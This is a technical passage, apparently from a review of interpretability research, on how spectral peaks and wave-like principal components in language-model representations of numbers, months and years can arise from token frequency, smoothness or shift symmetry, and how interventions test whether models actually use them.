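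The newest theorem supports part of the reconciliation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group, a neuron that squares its input and trains on the full table of combinations almost surely converges to one irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate). The neuron's Fourier coefficients at that representation form a rank-one matrix, as in the neurons that Wu and colleagues found. But a rank-one neuron doesn't have to be constant on cosets, so the theorem explains the peaks in the spectrum but not the cosets.

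## Number representations in language models and what a spectral peak shows

Ordinary numbers don't wrap around, but their last decimal digit repeats every ten numbers and their parity every two. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found waves with these periods in models trained on general text and concluded that the models use them to add. Later work found the same peaks in systems whose number representations hold almost no readable information about the last digit, so a peak alone doesn't show that the last digit can be read from a representation.

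### Taking the spectrum

The tokeniser of the Llama 3 models has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so we can take a DFT of each column of the matrix whose rows are the embeddings $e(0), \dots, e(999)$. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divide each coefficient by $\sqrt N$, with $N = 1000$, and collect the coefficients of all the columns at frequency $\nu = k/N$ in a vector $F_\nu$. The power at that frequency is $\|F_\nu\|^2$, and the period is $1/\nu$.

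Zhou and colleagues analyzed the numbers 0 to 520, which are single tokens in GPT-2-XL. The spectrum had clear peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and other pretrained models had similar peaks. GPT-2-XL trained from scratch only on addition had no such peaks.

### One pattern, several peaks

Four peaks need not mean four features. Suppose that one coordinate of the embedding depends only on the last digit, so that $x_{n+10} = x_n$. Write $n = r + 10m$, where $r$ is the last digit. The transform over 1,000 numbers then splits into two factors:

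$$X_k = \Big(\sum_{r=0}^{9} x_r\, e^{-2\pi i k r/1000}\Big)\Big(\sum_{m=0}^{99} e^{-2\pi i k m/100}\Big).$$

The second factor is zero unless $k$ is a multiple of 100, so all the power lies at the frequencies 0, 1/10, 2/10, ..., 9/10. Frequencies above 1/2 mirror those below it, which leaves the periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2.

Apart from the constant term, parity has power only at period 2, and the remainder modulo 5 has power only at periods 5 and 2.5. A coordinate that equals 1 for multiples of ten and 0 for other numbers has equal power at all ten frequencies. It produces every peak that Zhou and colleagues reported, even though it has the same value for 3 and 7.

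Peaks also depend on how many numbers go into the transform. With 1,000 numbers, periods that divide 1,000 fall exactly on a DFT frequency. A pure wave of period 7 would need $k = 142.86$, so it puts about 93% of its power at $k = 143$ and spreads the rest over the neighbouring frequencies. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, saw a period-2 peak in the model GPT-J when they used 360 numbers, but not when they used 361. With 361 numbers, a wave of period 2 falls midway between two frequencies, and each gets only about 40% of the power.

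### Removing the waves

To test whether GPT-2-XL uses the waves, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it on sums of two numbers up to 260, where it reached 99.7% accuracy. They then filtered out chosen frequencies by replacing each layer output with the closest vector that contributes nothing to the number logits at those frequencies. "Low" frequencies are those with periods longer than about 10. The table gives the accuracy after filtering.

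| Frequencies removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| High | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the low frequencies from the model's MLPs caused errors of 10, 50 or 100 but left the last digit correct. Removing the high frequencies from its attention caused only errors smaller than 6. The low frequencies therefore carry the rough size of the answer, which is not periodic, and the high frequencies determine the last digit.

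Zhou and colleagues also trained the smaller GPT-2 on addition from random weights, and it reached 54% accuracy. With frozen embeddings from the pretrained model, it reached 100% in all five runs. Pretraining evidently puts something useful into the embeddings, but this experiment doesn't show whether it is the periodic components, because the embeddings also contain everything else the model learned to put there.

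### The helix account of addition

Waves alone can't distinguish all numbers. For example, 14 and 114 share a position on every circle whose period divides 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore describe a number by circles and a straight line together. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the residual stream at the token for $a$ as

$$h(a) \approx C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\big]^\top, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

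where linear regression supplies the matrix $C$. One circle and a line make a helix; here four circles share the line.

They tested the fit by activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity during a run. They gave the model a problem $a' + b$, replaced the vector at the token for $a'$ with the helix's prediction for $a$, and measured how much the logit of $a + b$ rose. At the best layer of GPT-J, the real vector for $a$ raised it by 8.34 and the helix by 7.21. PCA with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the flexibility of the formula doesn't explain the result. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

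The circles alone scored 6.83, so the line mattered less than one might expect. A wave of period 100 does not repeat between 0 and 99, so it can already show roughly how large a number is.

Circles may suit addition better than a line, although a line is simpler. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but adding along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of the sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. Small errors change the answer on a long line because neighbouring numbers are much closer together than the ten positions on a period-10 circle.

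The helix fit did worse than PCA on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$, so it misses some structure in the number vectors. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, since the first principal component jumps at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$ from the helices for $a$ and $b$. They propose that the MLPs do this with the clock algorithm from modular addition, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the helices.

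In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, whose activity varies periodically with the sum. The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each neuron writes to the directions that represent its period. Switching these neurons off cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The model uses the same neurons to add months and weekdays.

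Feucht and colleagues also shifted the model's answers towards a chosen sum by turning the waves to the matching angles, but had to enlarge the circles tenfold to do so. Goodfire's summary of this work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" because of this enlargement.

### Peaks without readable digits

Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer language models such as Mamba, and two older methods, GloVe and FastText, that learn one fixed vector per word. The same peaks appear without a model if one replaces $e(n)$ with the frequency of the number $n$ in the training text and takes the spectrum of that single column, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

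They then asked whether a linear probe could read $n \bmod T$ from the embedding. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

The models in the controlled comparison have about 300 million parameters and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Each score is an average over 30 runs and uses only numbers held out from the probe's training. Holding numbers out is essential because a linear classifier can divide 1,000 linearly independent vectors in 1,024 dimensions into any classes.

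The transformer scored 96% for parity and 85% for the last digit. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, scored 95% and 78%. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored near zero for every modulus, as did the raw token frequencies, but the LSTM had more power at period 10 and its harmonics than the transformer. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 didn't change its scores, but adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer, raised them to 85% for parity and 39% for the last digit.

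The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, had a smaller effect that depended on the architecture. Switching from AdamW to Muon hardly changed the spectra, but it raised the last-digit score from 72% to 85% for the transformer and from 70% to 78% for Gated DeltaNet, and lowered it from 80% to 77% for Mamba-2.

A linear probe can also miss information that is present. The transformer's score for the remainder modulo 5 was only 64%, although the last digit determines that remainder. The digits 3 and 8 have the same remainder but are at opposite points on a circle of period 10, so a linear probe can't easily put them in one class without a separate pattern of period 5.

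Fu and colleagues next altered the training text and kept the transformer and optimiser the same. The peaks appeared after every change, but the last-digit scores were not always high.

| Training condition | Last-digit $\kappa$ |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers visible to one another | 77.2% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most 2 numbers visible to one another | 53.0% |
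| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| No number visible to any other | 45.0% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced with a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number redrawn at random, with overall frequencies kept | chance |

The last row shows that the peaks can arise just from how often each number appears. Whether the digits are readable depends on which words and other numbers appear nearby, and no single cue accounts for the whole score.

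Models trained only on addition get their periods from how the tokeniser splits numbers instead. In sums of up to nine digits, it cuts each number into groups of three digits, so each output token is the sum of the corresponding groups and any carry, modulo 1,000. Under both optimisers, these models developed spectral peaks and near-perfect probe scores for periods 2, 5 and 10. When every number and sum fitted into a single token, the task involved no modular addition. The spectra then varied with the optimiser and random seed, and the probe scores stayed near chance.

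Which remainders are readable also depends on the base. Training on base-15 addition made the remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 readable, while training on base-16 addition made none readable. Fu and colleagues attribute this to 10 and 15 splitting into coprime factors, which 16 doesn't.

In full-size language models, the peaks and the readable digits occur together. Across eight models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, the scores for the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 were all above 98%. The score for the remainder modulo 7 was near chance in seven of the models, but was 84% in DeepSeek-V3, the largest.

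### Why power does not guarantee separation

The theorem of Fu and colleagues compares two kinds of spread. Let $T$ divide $N$, and group the numbers by their remainder modulo $T$. The matrix $S_B$ is the covariance of the group means, and $S_W$ is the average covariance within the groups. The total power at period $T$ and its harmonics is

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} \|F_{\ell/T}\|^2 = N\,\mathrm{Tr}(S_B),$$

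where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(S_B)$ is the total variance of the group means. The peaks therefore measure how far apart the groups' centres are, but not whether the groups overlap. Theorem 1 has two parts:

1. If $\Phi_T = 0$, no linear probe can classify $n \bmod T$ above chance.
2. For any $T \ge 2$, any $C > 0$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there are embeddings with $\Phi_T > C$ for which no linear classifier has accuracy above $1/T + \varepsilon$.

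The first part is worded slightly too strongly. If $\Phi_T = 0$, all the group means coincide, and the logistic regression with the lowest loss gives every number the same probabilities. A linear classifier can still be more accurate than chance. For example, if four even numbers are at −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four odd numbers are all at 0, both means are 0, but a threshold at ½ classifies seven of the eight correctly.

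The proof of the second part uses a one-dimensional embedding. Take $N = 100$ and $T = 10$, and write $n = r + 10m$, with last digit $r$ and tens digit $m$. Set

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm.$$

The tens digit adds nothing at the harmonics of period 10, because for each $m$ the ten terms $e^{-2\pi i \ell r/10}$ sum to zero. So $\Phi_{10}$ does not depend on $B$. It equals $A^2 N(T^2-1)/12$, which is 825 when $A = 1$.

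| $B$ (with $A = 1$) | What $e(n)$ is | Power at 10/100 | Power at 11/100 | Linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the last digit | 262 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | the sum of the digits | 262 | 2.2 | at most 19% |
| 10 | the number itself | 262 | 218 | at most 19% |

At $B = 1$, the numbers 19, 28, 37, 46, 55, 64, 73, 82 and 91 all have the same embedding, 10. Numbers with the same digit sum have different last digits, so a probe can be right about at most one number for each of the 19 possible sums. No probe, linear or otherwise, can therefore get more than 19 of the 100 last digits right. The peak at period 10 is still about a hundred times higher than the values at neighbouring frequencies.

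At $B = 10$, the embedding is a straight line with no repeating part, yet it has exactly as much power at period 10 as the pure last-digit code. The neighbouring frequencies are almost as strong, so no peak stands out. A researcher has to compare a frequency's power with that of its neighbours to find a peak, and the digit sum shows that even a very tall peak isn't enough.

With more dimensions, the direction of the spread matters too. Fisher's discriminant, the largest eigenvalue of $S_W^{-1}S_B$, is the best ratio of between-group to within-group variance along any single direction. Fu and colleagues prove that

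$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N(T-1)\,\lambda_{\max}(S_W)} \;\le\; \lambda_{\max}(S_W^{-1}S_B) \;\le\; \frac{\Phi_T}{N\,\lambda_{\min}(S_W)},$$

provided that $S_W$ is invertible and the embedding has at least $T-1$ dimensions. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. The two limits differ by a factor of $T-1$ times the condition number of $S_W$, which is $\lambda_{\max}(S_W)/\lambda_{\min}(S_W)$. In the LSTM that number was 8,569, so for $T = 10$ the limits are about 77,000 times apart, and the power says very little about separability. The LSTM's actual discriminant was about a hundredth of the transformer's. Residual connections reduced the condition number to 1,048.

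### What the earlier claims rest on

Fu and colleagues name Nanda and colleagues, as well as Zhou and colleagues, among those who inferred modular structure from spectra. The criticism applies more to some of their claims than to others. For the embeddings of other pretrained models, Zhou and colleagues had only spectra, and a peak in those could come from token frequencies alone. Their evidence about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was limited to the models' answers, whose errors were all multiples of 10. Any method that gets the last digit right and a higher digit wrong would produce such errors.

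Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found that eight models shared the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings. This agreement does not prove that the models represent digits in the same way, because models that learn from similar text could share those frequencies even if they represent digits differently.

This weakness doesn't affect the filtering of GPT-2-XL, the helix patching or the deletions in the modular addition network, because those experiments changed a network's activity and measured its answers. Fu's group also found evidence that something beyond the peaks is useful for learning addition. They fine-tuned two of their transformers on addition, one previously trained on the original text and the other on the text with redrawn numbers. Both had the peaks, but the first learned much faster.

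*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) builds sines and cosines into a probe that identifies which of 1,000 numbers an embedding represents. The probe was almost always right in most models, even for numbers absent from its training, which is possible only if the embeddings follow a regular pattern. In Llama 3 1B it misidentified four numbers, and moving their embeddings towards the pattern reduced the model's error rate on additions involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings showed little of the wave pattern. It still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so accurate addition doesn't require embeddings of this form.

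Even where the waves are present and readable, they may be only part of what a model uses. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to place the inputs of month arithmetic closer to ideal circles, without training it on the answers. Its accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. When they copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy reached 37.3%, and copying random directions had the same negligible effect. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes that the training had made outside the circles.

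## Why principal components of non-periodic data look like waves

Shift symmetry, where the similarity of two items depends only on the distance between them, is enough to make the principal components of a model's vectors for months or years sine waves. The waves can look like a discovery about the model because PCA, unlike a DFT, isn't restricted to describing data as a sum of waves.

### Items on a ring

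Let $H$ be the matrix whose rows are the items' activation vectors, with the mean subtracted. PCA finds the eigenvectors of $H^\top H$. The matrix $K = HH^\top$, which contains the inner product of every pair of rows, has the same non-zero eigenvalues. The items' coordinates along a principal component are a unit eigenvector of $K$ multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, so the inner products alone determine how a PCA plot looks.

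Now put $N$ items on a ring and suppose that $K_{ij} = c(i-j)$, where $c$ is the same in both directions and repeats after $N$ steps. Each row of $K$ is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant. Multiply it by the wave $e^{2\pi i k n/N}$, where $n$ numbers the items:

$$\sum_{n} c(m-n)\, e^{2\pi i k n/N} = \Big(\sum_{r} c(r)\, e^{-2\pi i k r/N}\Big)\, e^{2\pi i k m/N}, \qquad r = m-n.$$

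The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. The constant is its eigenvalue and equals the $k$-th DFT coefficient of $c$. Because $c$ is symmetric, the waves at frequencies $k$ and $N-k$ have the same eigenvalue and combine into a cosine and a sine with equal variance. Plotting one against the other puts the items on a circle.

Suppose the similarity of two days of the week is 1, 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 when they are zero, one, two or three days apart. The constant wave has eigenvalue 2.75, and subtracting the mean removes it. The waves with one, two and three cycles per week have eigenvalues 1.29, 0.48 and 0.36, each occurring twice. The first two principal components therefore place the days at the corners of a regular heptagon and account for 61% of the variance, although we specified only how fast similarity falls with distance.

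### Items on a line

Years don't wrap around, so the first and last years in a list aren't neighbours. The similarity matrix is still constant along each diagonal (a Toeplitz matrix), but it isn't circulant, so the proof above fails. The components are wave-like anyway. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) solves the case where similarity falls exponentially with distance.

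Let the items fill the line from $x=-1$ to $x=1$, with similarity $e^{-|x-y|/\sigma}$. An eigenvector becomes a function $\phi$ that satisfies

$$\int_{-1}^{1} e^{-|x-y|/\sigma}\,\phi(y)\,dy = \lambda\,\phi(x).$$

Differentiating the exponential twice gives the same exponential divided by $\sigma^2$, plus a term from the sharp corner at $x=y$. The equation becomes

$$\lambda\phi'' = \frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\phi - \frac{2}{\sigma}\phi, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \phi'' = -k^2\phi \quad\text{with}\quad \lambda = \frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}.$$

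The solutions are sines and cosines. The ends of the line determine only which values of $k$ are possible. Subtracting the mean shifts the cosines by a constant and slightly changes their frequencies.

The spread of the items along component $n$ is proportional to the amplitude $a_n = \sqrt{\lambda_n}$. Karkada and colleagues derived the same amplitude formula for a ring, where $k_n = \pi n$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the first ring amplitude is $1/\sqrt{1+\pi^2/4} = 0.537$. The table compares the ring and the line.

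| $n$ | Cycles around the ring | Ring amplitude | Cycles along the line | Line amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.537 | 0.73 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.303 | 1.11 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.208 | 1.62 | 0.366 |

Each ring row stands for two components, a cosine and a sine. The line has only one component per row, and its waves don't complete a whole number of cycles. Plotting the line's first two components gives an arch whose ends turn inwards, so it's easy to mistake for a circle with a gap. The higher components add ripples to the arch, and *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports similar ripples in a model's vectors for character counts.

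### Months and years in ordinary text

These derivations assume shift symmetry. Karkada and colleagues, who call it translation symmetry, argue that text itself has this property. They started with word embedding models, which learn one vector per word purely from how often words appear near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, the relevant quantity is

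$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

The entry of $M$ for two words is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that training such a model approximately amounts to finding the leading eigenvectors of $M$ and scaling each by the square root of its eigenvalue. In English Wikipedia, they found that the entry for a pair of months or a pair of years depends mostly on the interval between them, and an exponential decay fits both cases well.

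Karkada and colleagues used the fitted decay to predict the shape of each set of vectors. The months should form a circle, and the years from 1700 to 2020 should form an open, rippled curve. Plotting any two components against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. The predictions matched both the word embeddings and the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a transformer they prompted with phrases such as "In the year 1776".

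The mismatches are informative too. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia's many articles about them break the symmetry. "May" had to be left out when computing the components of the word embeddings, since it is also a verb. Gemma splits years into separate digits, so it gives similar vectors to 1735 and 1835, which a smooth decay can't explain. The theory also predicts the components' relative amplitudes better than their absolute amplitudes. It assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, but the real matrix has about as many negative as positive ones.

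A similar pattern appears for places, in two dimensions. Karkada and colleagues built a similarity matrix for the 48 contiguous US states using only the distances between the states' centres. Its leading components vary slowly across the map, much like those of the trained models, although the states don't lie on a regular grid.

The waves also explain why linear probes can read years and map coordinates from language models. A linear probe for position has to build the straight line $f(x)=x$ as a weighted sum of the available waves, which is a Fourier series cut short. On a ring, the first $m$ sine–cosine pairs miss a fraction

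$$1 - \frac{6}{\pi^2}\sum_{n=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n^2}$$

of the variance in position. This is 39% for one pair, 11% for five and 6% for ten. On the open line with $\sigma = 0.5$, the first component by itself already captures 92%, because most of that wave is nearly straight. A linear probe that reads the year well is therefore no evidence that a model lays the years out along a straight line. It also needs testing on held-out years. When Karkada and colleagues trained probes on 60 years using 60 components, the training error vanished and the test error peaked.

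Their most surprising experiment tests where the circle of months comes from. They set the month–month entries of $M$ to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance, though they describe this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together. In 1,000-dimensional embeddings trained on a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The inner products between the month vectors were even close to the deleted co-occurrence values.

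This is because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. If every seasonal word peaks at its own time of year, the co-occurrence of any two depends on the gap between their peaks, so the matrix for the whole group is circulant. Its leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, and changing 144 entries barely affects the corresponding eigenvectors. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

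Word embedding models are not trained to calculate which month comes five months after November, but their embeddings of the months still form a circle. The circle is therefore not evidence that a model does calendar arithmetic.

### Random walks and shifted signals

Researchers in other fields saw these waves earlier and often mistook them for real patterns in their data. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020) describes two cases. A 1994 book on human genetics reported periodic effects in PCA of genetic data, and a 2016 paper on neural networks reported oscillations in PCA of a network's weights during training.

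Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that a random walk produces the same pictures. Suppose that each of $n$ steps is an independent random vector in a space with far more dimensions than steps. Different steps are then almost perpendicular, so the inner product of the positions at times $s$ and $t$ just counts the steps they share, which is the smaller of $s$ and $t$. This isn't translation symmetry, since later positions share more steps. But the inverse of the matrix has 2 along the diagonal and −1 on either side of it, except at one corner. That is a discrete version of the second derivative with its sign reversed, so the eigenvectors are again waves. For a long walk, the position along component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, and the component's share of the variance is

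$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The first three components account for 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. A simulated random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely followed the predicted Lissajous curves, although nothing in it oscillated. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then found that the training path of ResNet-50, an image network, had component variances resembling those of a random walk with drift. A smooth loop in a plot of training therefore needn't mean that the network passed through distinct phases.

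Shinn named the effect in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), which is aimed mainly at neuroscience. Dyer and Kording explain in their commentary, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), that oscillating components arise when signals are smooth in time or space, or when similar signals are shifted relative to each other. They warn that very different datasets can have similar components, so the components alone aren't enough to identify what produced the data.

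Small shifts work by a different route from smoothness. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers brain cells that all produce the same bump of activity, $z(t)$, at slightly different times. If cell $i$ has strength $a_i$ and time shift $\tau_i$, its response is

$$a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t) + \tfrac12 a_i\tau_i^2 z''(t).$$

The first component looks like the bump. The second looks like its slope, which is positive and then negative, and the third looks like its curvature, which has three lobes. They resemble waves of increasing frequency, even though the cells all have the same single-bump shape.

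With large shifts, the signal doesn't even need to be smooth. Konstantin (2012) made 1,000 copies of one random, jagged signal, rotated each copy by a random amount, and found sine and cosine waves among the principal components. Averaged over all rotations, the covariance of two points depends only on the distance between them, so the covariance matrix is circulant whatever the signal looks like.

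Economists have a related problem with series that drift slowly, such as prices. *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024) shows that PCA can find apparent common factors in such data that reflect how strongly each series depends on its own past.

### Circles that a model uses

A language model may still use a circle found in its activations. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the weekday and month circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B without choosing those concepts in advance. They grouped SAE atoms that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and searched the results for features that no rotation could split into simpler parts. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first measured how strongly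 the whole feature was active.

To find out whether the models use the circles, they asked questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and similar questions about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. They then fitted a circle to the vectors at the token for the starting day, moved the vector to another day's point on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle with its average over all the questions, so that only the circle distinguished one starting day from another. In early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as much as copying in the whole vector from a question with that starting day.

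The plane the SAE found worked nearly as well as one fitted to these questions. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it lowered the original answer's logit to 2.01 below the new answer's, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. The SAE's plane still gave a gap of 2.32 when applied unchanged to layer 6, where the fitted plane had almost no effect. When Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the circle, the angle largely determined the answer.

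These interventions show that the model can read the starting day from the circle, but not that it finds the answer by rotating around the circle. Feucht and colleagues looked for this rotation in Llama 3.1 8B and didn't find it. The circle was present at the token for the starting day or month. In layer 18, at the last token of the question, the model combines that information with the number of days or months, but a circle for the answer didn't appear reliably at that token until layers 22 to 25.

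Instead, the model adds in base 10 and converts the sum afterwards. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of layer 18's output from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, since August is the eighth month. Copying from $6+8$ into a question about months tended to produce February. The same method recovered the correct sum for many questions that the model got wrong, such as 30 for twenty months after October, so those errors came from the conversion.

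### Separating the claims

A wave-like plot can prompt the claims that the concept is cyclic, that the components are sinusoidal, and that the network computes with them. Each claim needs its own evidence. Years aren't cyclic, yet their components are wave-like, and Engels and colleagues list twentieth-century years among GPT-2's circular features. GPT-2 also has circles for weekdays and months, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

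To test a claim that a concept is cyclic, a researcher can compare it with the natural alternative, that the items lie on an open line. The researcher can fit how similarity decays with distance, then compare the predictions for a line and a ring. On a ring, the first and last items are neighbours, the components come in pairs with equal variance, and the waves complete whole cycles. A two-dimensional plot can hide all of these differences.

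The sinusoidal components may contain nothing that smoothness doesn't already explain, and testing this requires a control that is just as smooth. Shuffling the items is a poor control because it destroys the smoothness, so real data may beat a shuffled version only because neighbouring items are alike. (For the same reason, the smooth polynomial was a better comparison for Kantamneni and Tegmark's number helix than the shuffled numbers were.) A better control is surrogate data, random vectors generated with the same decay of similarity as the real ones. If PCA of the surrogates gives the same waves, the waves are not evidence of a special periodic code. The surrogates should share only the overall rate of decay, since copying the full similarity matrix would also copy any genuine periodicity. In climate research, Allen and Smith's *Monte Carlo SSA* similarly tests for oscillations against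 "coloured" noise, whose neighbouring values are correlated.

The order of the components also helps distinguish real oscillations from phantom ones. Phantom oscillations have one frequency per component, and the lower frequencies explain more variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) used this to argue that a pattern in a network trained on nuclear physics was not a phantom. The network's first two components for the number of protons separate even from odd. A pattern that changes sign at every step has the highest possible frequency, so it would come last if smoothness alone produced it. By the same reasoning, the short-period peaks in number embeddings can't come from smoothness alone.

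Only interventions can show that a network computes with a shape, and they need their own controls. Engels and colleagues suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously. They had seen "very early on Monday" move towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this suggestion in Llama 3.1 8B and found the same movement for clock times, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the vectors about as far.

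They then used prompts where the model had to predict an hour, such as when a train leaves on Wednesday. Pushing the weekday's vector halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction outside the circle, computed from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. A push of that size in a random direction did almost nothing. The model represents the time of day, but not by position on the weekday circle.

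The layer also matters. When Gupta and colleagues moved the vector steadily around the circle in layer 2, the model's output changed in steps, staying nearly constant near each day and changing quickly between days. In layer 28, near the output, the same movement changed the output much more smoothly, because little computation remained to push the vector towards one day or another. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Part of the stepped pattern comes from the weekday names among the possible output tokens, but a weaker version remained without those tokens.

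This result may not extend to quantities that really are continuous. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving between the average vectors for neighbouring values smoothly changes a model's descriptions of colours and temperatures. Gupta and colleagues' experiments are a reason to repeat that test in early layers, where the rest of the network still processes the intermediate points.

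## Quantities that do not repeat: ringing, leakage and local features

The DFT treats a sequence as if its last value were followed by its first, which is wrong for a year, a price or a count of characters. The representation is still exact, but it can have many terms, and much of it may describe the artificial jump from the last value back to the first.

The table compares four eight-point sequences in their original form and as waves.

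| Sequence | Values | Non-zero values | Non-zero DFT coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle of a cosine | 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 6 | 2 |
| Step | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Spike | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Ramp | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 7 | 8 |

The ramp shows the waste most clearly, because a starting value and a slope describe it completely, but the DFT needs all eight coefficients. Apart from the constant term, the coefficients have magnitude $4/\sin(\pi k/8)$, which falls only from 10.5 at $k=1$ to 4 at $k=4$.

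### Leakage and aliasing

The ramp becomes a sawtooth when it is repeated end to end, climbing to 7 and dropping back to 0. The waves have to reproduce that drop even though it isn't in the data. Smith (2007), in *Frequencies in the "Cracks"*, describes such a join as a "glitch" that adds energy across the whole spectrum. This is why the embedding $e(n)=n$ had as much power at period 10 as a pure last-digit code.

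When a wave doesn't complete a whole number of cycles in the sequence, its power spreads across all the DFT frequencies. This is called leakage, and it also happened to the wave of period 7 over 1,000 numbers. For example, the complex wave $e^{2\pi i(1.5)n/8}$ completes one and a half cycles over eight points. The two nearest frequencies, $k=1$ and $k=2$, hold only 82% of its power, and the other six hold the rest. A longer sequence doesn't prevent leakage. Smith notes that a wave one and a half steps away from a DFT frequency still registers there at about a fifth of its full amplitude, whatever the sequence's length.

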